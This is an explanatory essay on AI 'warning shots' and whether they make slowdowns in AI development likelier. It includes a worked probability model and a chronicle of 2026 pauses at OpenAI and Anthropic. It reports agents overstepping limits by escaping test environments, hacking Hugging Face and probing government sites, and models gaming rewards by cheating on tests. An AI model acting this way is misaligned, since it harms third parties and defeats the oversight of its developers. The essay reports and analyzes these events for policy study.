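# AI slowdowns after warning shots, and the research that pays off when they happen

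## What is an AI warning shot, and what kinds of slowdown could follow one?

In AI safety writing, a warning shot is a visible AI incident that reveals a serious danger but causes far less harm than the worst case. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. The break-in lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' part in it on July 21.

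Many people who work on AI policy expect that if companies and governments ever slow AI development, they will do so after a warning shot. Until one happens, the worst risks sound like science fiction to many officials. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) reported that experts took the breach as a wake-up call and warned that more worrying behavior might come next. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction, by one company or many, in how fast the most advanced AI becomes more capable.

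### What counts as a warning shot

An AI warning shot is unplanned, and people notice it without looking for it. Some evidence about dangerous AI comes instead from laboratories, where researchers control the conditions and can end the run. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, retells a case from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who programmed a simulation to test its digital organisms in isolation and delete any that replicated too fast. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and "play dead" during it. Specialists can learn a good deal from such a result, but it affects nobody outside the laboratory.

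An ordinary accident does harm but gives little evidence about more capable systems. A crash caused by a self-driving car misreading a junction is usually an ordinary accident. Carlsmith sets a similar lower limit on what counts as a warning. He worries most about systems that act well in tests while planning to seek power later, which requires some understanding of themselves and their situation. He therefore does not count false statements by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a warning of this behavior.

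Writers disagree more about the upper limit. An explainer for newcomers, *What is a "warning shot"?*, allows for extreme damage, even a global catastrophe, as long as someone survives to take the warning. The narrower sense is more useful for thinking about slowdowns, since governments in the middle of a global catastrophe would be busy dealing with the damage. The explainer also defines a warning shot by its effect, as an event that greatly increases concern about AI. This makes warning shots cause alarm by definition, so it is better to define them by what they reveal, which leaves open whether anybody responds.

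The Hugging Face breach fits the narrower definition, although it began inside a test. Nobody staged the escape, it reached another company's systems, and the harm was small compared with what more capable models could do in the same way.

### Agents, rewards and misalignment

The models in that incident were frontier models, meaning AI models among the most capable at a given time. They were working as agents, which are models that use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out long tasks without a person directing each step.

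Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often a program) scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. How the model earned a high score doesn't affect the training unless the developers have found a way to grade that too.

This makes reward hacking possible, which is earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. OpenAI gives an example from training in its technical report on the incident. An agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward, so training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI reviewed the training runs that contributed to the incident and found that cheating had become more frequent as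 training went on.

Misalignment is the broader problem of an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Reward hacking is a common and often mild case of it. OpenAI acknowledges that all current frontier language models do it, and a model that cheats on a test may have no aim beyond a high score. Penalizing the bad behavior is the obvious remedy, but it can fail. In Carlsmith's example, a developer penalizes a model for lying. The model may learn not to lie, or it may learn to avoid only the lies the developer can detect. In both cases, the developer stops seeing lies.

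### The term before 2025

The explainer credits the first use of "warning shot" in AI safety writing to Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined a world that had handed much of its economy and administration to AI systems, some of which sought influence for themselves. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated corporation might take the money and run. Christiano expected people to understand the general pattern but struggle to judge the total risk. Precautions would also be expensive, so society might not respond "until we have a clear warning shot". Another difficulty, he thought, was that the better people became at catching small failures early, the fewer medium-sized ones they would see.

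Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, was more hopeful. He argued in 2020 that if AI progress was gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it became catastrophic, and would presumably not continue with systems that kept failing.

Carlsmith's own report, first circulated in 2021, has a section on warning shots. He used the term for attempts by fairly weak AI systems to gain or keep power in unintended ways, which people then notice and correct. This is broader than the usage above because it includes attempts that testers deliberately provoke in a contained setting. Carlsmith wanted such warnings to come early, when they are easier to control and leave more time for research. But he thought it overoptimistic to rely on them, because people can recognize a problem without solving it. Some developers may continue because they think the risk is lower than others do,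 or because they will accept it for profit or power. He compared this to climate change, which was still a growing problem when he wrote, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments took up the issue at high levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s.

### From one company's pause to an international halt

A slowdown can take several forms. A pause stops a specified kind of training or deployment for a time. Pacing slows capability gains, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. A coordinated halt is a pause that several leading developers or states observe under shared terms. The table lists arrangements from weakest to strongest.

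| Form | Who decides | What stops | Who can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses | Its own leadership | The kinds of training or use it names | Every competitor |
| Several companies pace together | Company heads, by voluntary agreement | Nothing outright; capability gains slow | Companies outside the agreement, and any member that quits |
| Binding national limit | A legislature, or a regulator acting under its laws | Whatever the law names, for every developer in the country | Developers abroad |
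| International halt | Governments, by treaty or a similar agreement | Frontier development and deployment in the countries that join | Countries that stay out, and anyone who cheats undetected |

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is an example of the weakest form of slowdown. An agent in a training run had got past the company's network restrictions and reached the live internet. The Indian news agency IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. OpenAI set the condition for restarting and decided for itself when it had been met. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to "hit pause"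 again as new problems emerged.

A company that stops alone falls behind rivals that don't. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if they all held back. Carlsmith describes how the pressure can escalate when one developer accepts more risk to keep its place, its rivals respond by doing the same, and the first then has reason to accept still more.

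Slowing down together is meant to solve this problem, and in 2026 company leaders began to ask for it. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI firms to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* by the commentator Parekh (2026). *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes an earlier statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards. Public agreements like this aren't binding, so a company can change its mind and speed up again, and outsiders may not find out for some time.

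Developers can't quit a slowdown that national law requires. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, US Congress members Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. Amodei went further in a November 30 essay, in which he also revealed a training delay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the essay's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access inside an AI company), a speed limit, and pacing in general. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system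 improves itself and then uses its improved abilities to do so again.

Governments sometimes act faster than legislatures. Parekh writes that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. A sales ban pauses only deployment, so a company can keep training its next model during the ban.

The most detailed case for the strongest form of slowdown comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI that would last until the field is justifiably confident that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. They think this could take decades of research. They also acknowledge that a Halt would be hard to bring about, would delay the benefits of AI, and is not a complete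 strategy.

Barnett and Scher distinguish the Halt from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting on demand. Someone who opposes a Halt today can still want that machinery to exist. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published in July 2026, relies on much the same distinction. It asks the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), but it does not commit signatories to slowing down. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including Amodei's and Pachocki's, and described the tools as a way to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

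### Why an incident alone may not change the rules

The two stronger forms need governments to act. In the political scientist John Kingdon's widely used account of when they do, three streams each develop largely at their own pace. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials and the public think need attention, and a disaster, a shocking statistic or an obvious policy failure can push one of them to the top. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists have worked out and consider feasible and affordable. The politics stream consists of the public mood, the people in office and the interest groups for or against a change. When the three come together, they open a policy window, a short period in which rules can be changed in ways that were not politically possible before.

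All three have to come together at the same time. Officials with an alarming problem and no workable proposal tend to order a review or adopt whatever draft is available. A sound proposal goes unused if nobody feels the problem it addresses, and even a pressing problem with a good solution goes unsolved if the people in power don't want to act. Because attention also fades, Kingdon gave an important role to policy entrepreneurs, who keep a proposal ready and push it when the opportunity comes.

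The release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 partly opened a window of this kind. ChatGPT drew about 100 million users in two months. Several governments set up AI safety institutes, and European lawmakers amended their draft AI Act. But the declaration that governments produced at Bletchley Park in Britain, a year after the release, was not binding.

A warning shot acts mainly on the problem stream. It may also shift the public mood, but somebody still has to draft the law or treaty, and the people in office may be unmoved. In September 2026 President Donald Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on AI dangers, but later that week, Condon reports, Trump told journalists that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

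Anyone who expects a warning shot therefore needs to know whether an incident makes a slowdown more likely, and which work done beforehand would be most valuable in a post-incident world, meaning a possible future in which a warning shot has happened and governments and companies are deciding whether to slow down. One candidate is diagnosis, which means establishing what an AI system did in an incident, why it did it, and whether other systems would do the same. Another is verification, which means checking that a developer or state keeps to an agreed limit, using methods that distrustful parties accept. People could also write ready-made proposals, such as laws, treaty texts or emergency plans that governments could adopt soon after an incident, or prepare alignment research that would use the time a slowdown gains.

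## Why would slowdowns be likelier in the worlds where AI is dangerous?

Slowing AI development is costly and hard to coordinate, so companies and governments rarely do it without a strong reason. A warning shot can give them one. If warning shots happen more often when AI systems are dangerous, slowdowns will tend to come when they are most needed. This can be true even if the people deciding on a slowdown don't know how dangerous AI is.

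A "world" in this argument is one way the future could turn out, given what people know today. In a dangerous world, developing AI at full speed would end in catastrophe, for example because misaligned systems take control. In a safe world it wouldn't, perhaps because alignment proves easy. Risk comes in degrees, but two kinds of world are enough to show how the argument works.

### Why slowdowns are rare without an incident

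Slowing down AI means giving up some of its benefits, or at least waiting longer for them. Supporters of a slowdown take this drawback seriously too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post that favors a slowdown, calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets".

Rivals are the bigger obstacle. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that voluntary pauses had not happened even though leading researchers were warning of human extinction. OpenAI has since paused by itself, but a lone pause achieves much less than a shared one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates the difference with a model of a leading developer and a follower six months behind. The modelers assume that if the leader pauses alone to work on safety, the follower catches up in about 12 months. In their main case, the chance of a global catastrophe is then 29%,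 even if the leader picks the best moment to stop. If both sides keep to a shared pause, the chance falls to 6.7% with a 24-month pause and 2.3% with a 36-month pause. These percentages depend on hazard levels that the modelers chose, so the gap between lone and shared pauses is more informative than any single figure.

Governments will pause AI development together only if they want to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. It acknowledges that the United States and China are not worried enough to agree to this.

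Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In an August 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a website on law and national security, he estimated that US companies were about six months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States wanted to keep that lead, it could slow down by only a few months. But Kokotajlo thinks slowing down first would hurt the United States less than many people in Washington assume. Chinese progress builds largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too, according to a summary of another interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

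### How an incident lowers the political cost

Restricting AI after an incident is easier to defend than restricting it because of a prediction, since officials can point to something that has already gone wrong. Rival governments have seen the same incident, so each has some reason to believe the others are worried.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how this could lead to an agreement. In its scenario, set in the late 2020s, the United States and China have each merged their AI companies into a national project. A rogue AI system then carries out a cyberattack that takes down critical infrastructure and kills hundreds of people. Governments see the attack as an early sign of much larger problems and agree to ease the race, for instance by limiting the size of new training runs. The scenario is meant to be plausible, but it is not a forecast.

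According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), people commonly predict that a limited disaster will be a "Chernobyl moment" for AI and bring about global cooperation, although the paper's own model of the race suggests otherwise. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is based on the same idea. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's retelling, a series of alarming events first convinces the US government that the situation is getting out of control. The post cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready when one comes.

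An incident can also reassure people. According to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, early attempts by weak AI systems to do harm will look amateurish, or even adorable, like a small child threatening to kill someone. After a near miss, some people conclude that they must take the danger seriously, and others conclude that it was exaggerated because nothing bad happened. The essay notes that some people treat the Cold War's many near misses as evidence that the risk was never very high. If the reassuring interpretation is more common, a warning shot does little to make a slowdown more likely.

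### Why dangerous systems would cause more incidents

Small incidents and catastrophes can have the same cause. Suppose reward hacking during training teaches AI agents to get around restrictions. Weaker agents trained this way will sometimes break out of a test environment and get caught, and more capable ones could do much more damage. If training does not teach this behavior, both small incidents and catastrophes are less likely.

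This reasoning underlies Ben Garfinkel's hope that people would notice a serious problem well before it became catastrophic. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* reports a similar argument but is skeptical of it. The argument is that many weak models will try something harmful and fail before any model is capable enough to succeed, and that with many systems in use, only one has to act too early to reveal the problem.

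Safe worlds have incidents too. A criminal can use a well-behaved model in an attack, and mild reward hacking can cause an incident without leading to anything worse. The argument therefore depends on warning shots being more common in dangerous worlds than in safe ones. The link between danger and warning shots would be weaker if the most dangerous systems gave no visible sign of trouble. *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says it is hard to predict whether major alarming events will happen at all.

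### The formulas

Let D mean that the world is dangerous, W that a warning shot happens, and S that a slowdown happens. P(S | D) is the probability of a slowdown given that the world is dangerous. A slowdown in a dangerous world can come after a warning shot or without one, so its probability has two parts:

P(S | D) = P(W | D) × P(S | W) + P(no W | D) × P(S | no W)

The same formula with "no D" in place of D gives the probability of a slowdown in a safe world. The overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each kind of world is:

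P(S) = P(D) × P(S | D) + P(no D) × P(S | no D)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the probability that the world is dangerous if a slowdown happens:

P(D | S) = P(D) × P(S | D) / P(S)

In these formulas, danger affects the chance of a slowdown only through warning shots. But a company might find alarming behavior in its own laboratory and slow down without telling anyone why. Slowdowns would then be even more common in dangerous worlds than the formulas imply.

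### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented. The chance that the world is dangerous is 0.3. A warning shot has probability 0.5 in a dangerous world and 0.1 in a safe one. A slowdown has probability 0.4 after a warning shot and 0.05 without one. The table shows what would happen on average in 10,000 worlds.

| | Dangerous worlds | Safe worlds | All worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of worlds | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
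| With a warning shot | 1,500 | 700 | 2,200 |
| Slowdown after a warning shot | 600 | 280 | 880 |
| Slowdown without a warning shot | 75 | 315 | 390 |
| All slowdowns | 675 | 595 | 1,270 |

Slowdowns happen in 675 of the 3,000 dangerous worlds, a chance of 0.225, compared with 0.085 in safe worlds. Across all 10,000 worlds there are 1,270 slowdowns, a chance of 0.127. Since 675 of those 1,270 are in dangerous worlds, the probability that AI is dangerous given a slowdown, P(D | S), is 0.53, up from 0.3 before anyone knew whether there would be a slowdown.

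Warning shots come before 880 of the slowdowns (69%), and these slowdowns account for the whole increase in the chance that the world is dangerous. That chance is 68% after a warning shot. For slowdowns without one, it is only 19%, which is below the original 30% because the absence of a warning shot is mild evidence of safety.

Some research helps only if AI is dangerous and a slowdown happens, such as an alignment project that needs two years without new frontier models. Its expected value is the probability that both conditions hold, multiplied by how much good the research does when they hold. Someone who treats danger and a slowdown as independent would multiply 0.3 by 0.127 and get 0.0381. The correct probability is 675 in 10,000, or 0.0675, so the research is worth 1.77 times what they would estimate.

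### Which inputs matter

The size of the error in the simple multiplication has a formula of its own:

P(D and S) − P(D) × P(S) = P(D) × P(no D) × [P(W | D) − P(W | no D)] × [P(S | W) − P(S | no W)]

In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.0294. The first term in square brackets is how much danger changes the probability of a warning shot, and the second is how much a warning shot changes the probability of a slowdown. If either is zero, the product is zero and the simple multiplication is correct. If a warning shot made a slowdown less likely, for instance by speeding up a race, the product would be negative and the simple multiplication would overstate the value of the research.

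The next table varies one input at a time. The multiplier is the true value of the research divided by its value under the simple multiplication.

| Change to the example | Slowdown, all worlds | Slowdown, dangerous worlds | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 22.5% | 1.77 |
| No warning shots in safe worlds | 10.3% | 22.5% | 2.20 |
| Warning shots equally common in both (0.5) | 22.5% | 22.5% | 1.00 |
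| Slowdowns only after warning shots | 8.8% | 20.0% | 2.27 |
| Slowdown without a warning shot at 0.2 | 24.4% | 30.0% | 1.23 |
| Slowdown without a warning shot at 0.4 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 1.00 |
| Slowdown after a warning shot at 0.2 | 8.3% | 12.5% | 1.51 |
| Danger at 0.1 | 9.9% | 22.5% | 2.27 |
| Danger at 0.7 | 18.3% | 22.5% | 1.23 |

The multiplier falls quickly when slowdowns have other causes. An economic downturn, a chip shortage or public anger about lost jobs could lead governments or companies to slow AI development whether or not AI threatened a catastrophe. If such causes make a slowdown as likely without a warning shot as after one, a slowdown is no evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

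The chance of danger also matters, and people disagree about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the risk AI poses to humanity over the next century. The correlation makes the biggest proportional difference for people who think danger is unlikely. Someone who is nearly sure that AI is dangerous learns little from a slowdown, because almost all slowdowns would happen in dangerous worlds anyway. The multiplier can't be larger than 1/P(D). Kokotajlo thinks losing control of AI is more likely than not under current race conditions, so for him the multiplier is below 2.

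A high multiplier doesn't by itself make research valuable. If near misses reassure people and the chance of a slowdown after a warning shot drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the multiplier falls only from 1.77 to 1.51. But the chance that danger and a slowdown coincide drops from 0.0675 to 0.0375, so the research loses almost half its value.

### How one forecast changed after an incident

The Hugging Face break-in offers a rough check on the assumption that incidents make slowdowns more likely. Kevin Frazier, the host of the Lawfare podcast, said on the show that after the incident Kokotajlo's team raised its probability of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered its probability that the United States would race ahead without slowing at all from 30% to 20%.

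Both changes are in the direction the argument predicts, but the increase for Plan A is small. In the invented example, a warning shot more than triples the chance of a slowdown, from 12.7% to 40%. The forecast for Plan A rose by only a fifth. If the break-in were the only kind of warning shot that mattered, the multiplier for research that depends on Plan A could be at most 18 divided by 15, or 1.2.

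The team may have thought that an incident like this makes little difference to whether two rival governments reach a deal. It may also have expected such an incident all along and already factored it into the original 15%. The multiplier is low in both cases, since an incident expected in almost every world is weak evidence about whether a world is dangerous or safe. A more harmful incident could change the forecast much more. Kokotajlo also called the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" statement, released the same month, very encouraging, so the break-in may not explain the whole revision.

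How much the correlation matters depends on what counts as a slowdown. If the chance of no slowdown is 20%, the chance of some slowdown, even one of a few months, could be as high as 80%. If a slowdown is that likely, it will happen in most safe worlds too, so the correlation hardly affects the value of preparing for it. The correlation matters more for stronger and rarer measures, such as a verified deal between the United States and China.

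### Why a low overall chance can mislead

Rodriguez and Cox report that the creators of AI 2040 put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. This figure includes safe worlds, where research to prevent a catastrophe isn't needed. The value of such research depends on the chance of a slowdown in dangerous worlds, so a low overall figure doesn't by itself show that preparing for a slowdown is a poor use of time.

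In the worked example, the probability of a slowdown is 12.7% across all worlds and 22.5% among dangerous ones. The difference is larger when we compare research that needs a slowdown with research that helps only if AI development continues at full speed. Overall, there are about seven worlds without a slowdown for every world with one, but among dangerous worlds the ratio is about three and a half to one. Research that needs a slowdown therefore deserves twice as much weight, relative to the alternative, as the overall figures suggest.

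Even so, most dangerous worlds in the example have no slowdown. This fits the advice in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) to work mainly on plans for worlds where political will is limited. Greenblatt ranks strategies by the political will they require, and estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with the most will and 75% with the least. The correlation between danger and slowdowns strengthens the case for preparing for a slowdown, but it doesn't show that preparation should take priority over work that helps without one.

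The overall chance of a slowdown also limits how high the chance can be in dangerous worlds. Even if every slowdown happened in a dangerous world, P(S | D) would be P(S) divided by P(D). With a 5% overall chance of a slowdown and a 30% chance of danger, P(S | D) could be at most about 17%.

Research still has to make a difference once a slowdown begins. It plausibly could, since Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens, which leaves much risk to reduce.

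None of this is a reason to wait for an incident before slowing down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for cautious limits now, because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous abilities. In the example, a campaign that raised the chance of a slowdown without a warning shot from 5% to 20% would reduce the multiplier to 1.23. It would also raise the chance of a slowdown in a dangerous world from 22.5% to 30%, which would make research that depends on a slowdown more valuable.

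## Did the incidents of 2026 slow AI development?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed work on new models twice. Three of the four slowdowns came within weeks of incidents in which AI agents took unauthorized actions on the internet. Anthropic says the fourth did not follow an incident. All four were partial and fairly short, each company acted alone, and AI progress sped up over the same months.

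### Caution before July

The argument about warning shots depends on slowdowns being more common after an incident than without one. The first half of 2026 gives a rough baseline, and Anthropic, at least, was already becoming more careful before the summer's incidents. Gizmodo reports that in early April the company began moving employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy work. Around the same time, it said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, though it released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said then that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

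Anthropic also published a blog post in June that warned about AI models improving themselves. Axios describes the post as a call for a global pause in AI development. The Executive Brief, a website, describes a weaker proposal, in which leading developers would have "systems in place" that allowed a pause and would study the subject before a pause was needed. The US government's twenty-day ban on selling Anthropic's best models came the same month.

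These measures limited releases, moved staff or prepared for a later decision. Stopping training is a bigger step, and OpenAI was the first leading company to say it had done so, after its models broke into Hugging Face.

### July and August: the first pauses

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the July 11–13 break-in, and on August 18 it described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the incident, it stopped running frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of job before letting it resume.

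Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", Axios reported on July 30. He said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later told a podcast that the company might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare for new levels of capability.

Anthropic's models had also misbehaved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, which the company disclosed on July 30, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic had run the models without their usual cyber safeguards for testing, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions on the live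 internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had intentionally given the model internet access for that test.

By the end of July, employees of the leading AI companies had published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. Press counts of the signatures range from just over 1,100 to more than 1,200, depending on when each outlet counted. The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours. Some signatories wanted more than the letter asked for. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown.

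Nolan writes that the incidents prompted the letter, and that some people in the industry thought the letter had directly caused the training pauses. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, suggested that the pauses might be a success for the letter. He added that next time the companies should act before losing control of their models. Mowshowitz writes in his August blog post, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, that many people became far more alarmed as more details of the break-in came out.

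In its August 18 announcement, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in, and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework is the company's set of rules for matching safeguards to dangerous abilities. OpenAI had concluded on August 7 that Astra might have reached this level, and Axios reported that day that the company was slowing Astra's release.

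The pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weak points, and extend its monitoring, which had mainly covered the work OpenAI considered riskiest and had left out some runs in which models used tools. On August 18, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other Astra jobs that did not yet meet the new security rules. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

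Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the response Anthropic announced on August 31. Anthropic had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them. For several weeks, it had also stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models attempt tasks and receive scores. It wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around those environments. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the announcement, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic had set no end date for the pause on outside tests.

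This was a change from Anthropic's earlier position that it had no immediate need to pause over advancing capabilities as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

### September: a call to slow down and a second pause at OpenAI

On September 12, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind over the previous few months. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. The second reason was the Hugging Face break-in.

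Amodei reasoned about the break-in the way people who expect warning shots hope leaders will. He accepted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thought a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought the problem extended beyond OpenAI, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the break-in had been its own.

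The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei by that night, but his proposal was fairly modest. He wrote that pacing meant companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. It did not mean halting training or technical progress. Anthropic committed to the first of his three steps, embedded evaluators. It could not achieve the second and third alone, because they required coordination among companies in democratic countries and then between governments worldwide.

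The incident that led to OpenAI's second pause came eight days later, on September 20. An agent that was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web got onto the live internet and used a public chatbot service, according to IANS. OpenAI stopped the run. It had assumed that the model could not get online and that its monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

On September 25, OpenAI also disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon reports that the agents do not appear to have disclosed any nonpublic information, but OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

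OpenAI announced the wider pause hours after that disclosure. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hoped these documents would eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use.

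The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It lasted 11 days, counting from the day OpenAI stopped the first run. The company first described the work behind the restart on October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had built an offline environment for training and had its strongest models attack the boundaries, which uncovered more weaknesses. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems.

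### November: a delay without an incident

Anthropic's second slowdown affected pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

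Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted Anthropic's decision to pause pretraining for six weeks, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard than it could meet at the time. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

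He could also extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to working on safety (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

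The company is also trying out a smaller rule. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people.

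The table compares the four slowdowns.

| Decided by | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Use of the time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face break-in; signs of dangerous hacking ability in Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks; longer for the largest planned run | Securing research environments, wider monitoring | OpenAI's decision, after new safeguards |
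| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorized actions by Claude models during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments; cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Several weeks; longer for some environments and outside tests | Real-time monitoring, stronger barriers around training | Anthropic's decision; some parts still on hold on August 31 |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reaching the live internet | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Closing the gap, testing containment | OpenAI's decision that its conditions were met |
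| Anthropic, November | A higher internal standard; no incident, according to Amodei | Start of pretraining for the next model | At least six weeks, until January | Protecting model weights, alignment | Still in effect in early December |

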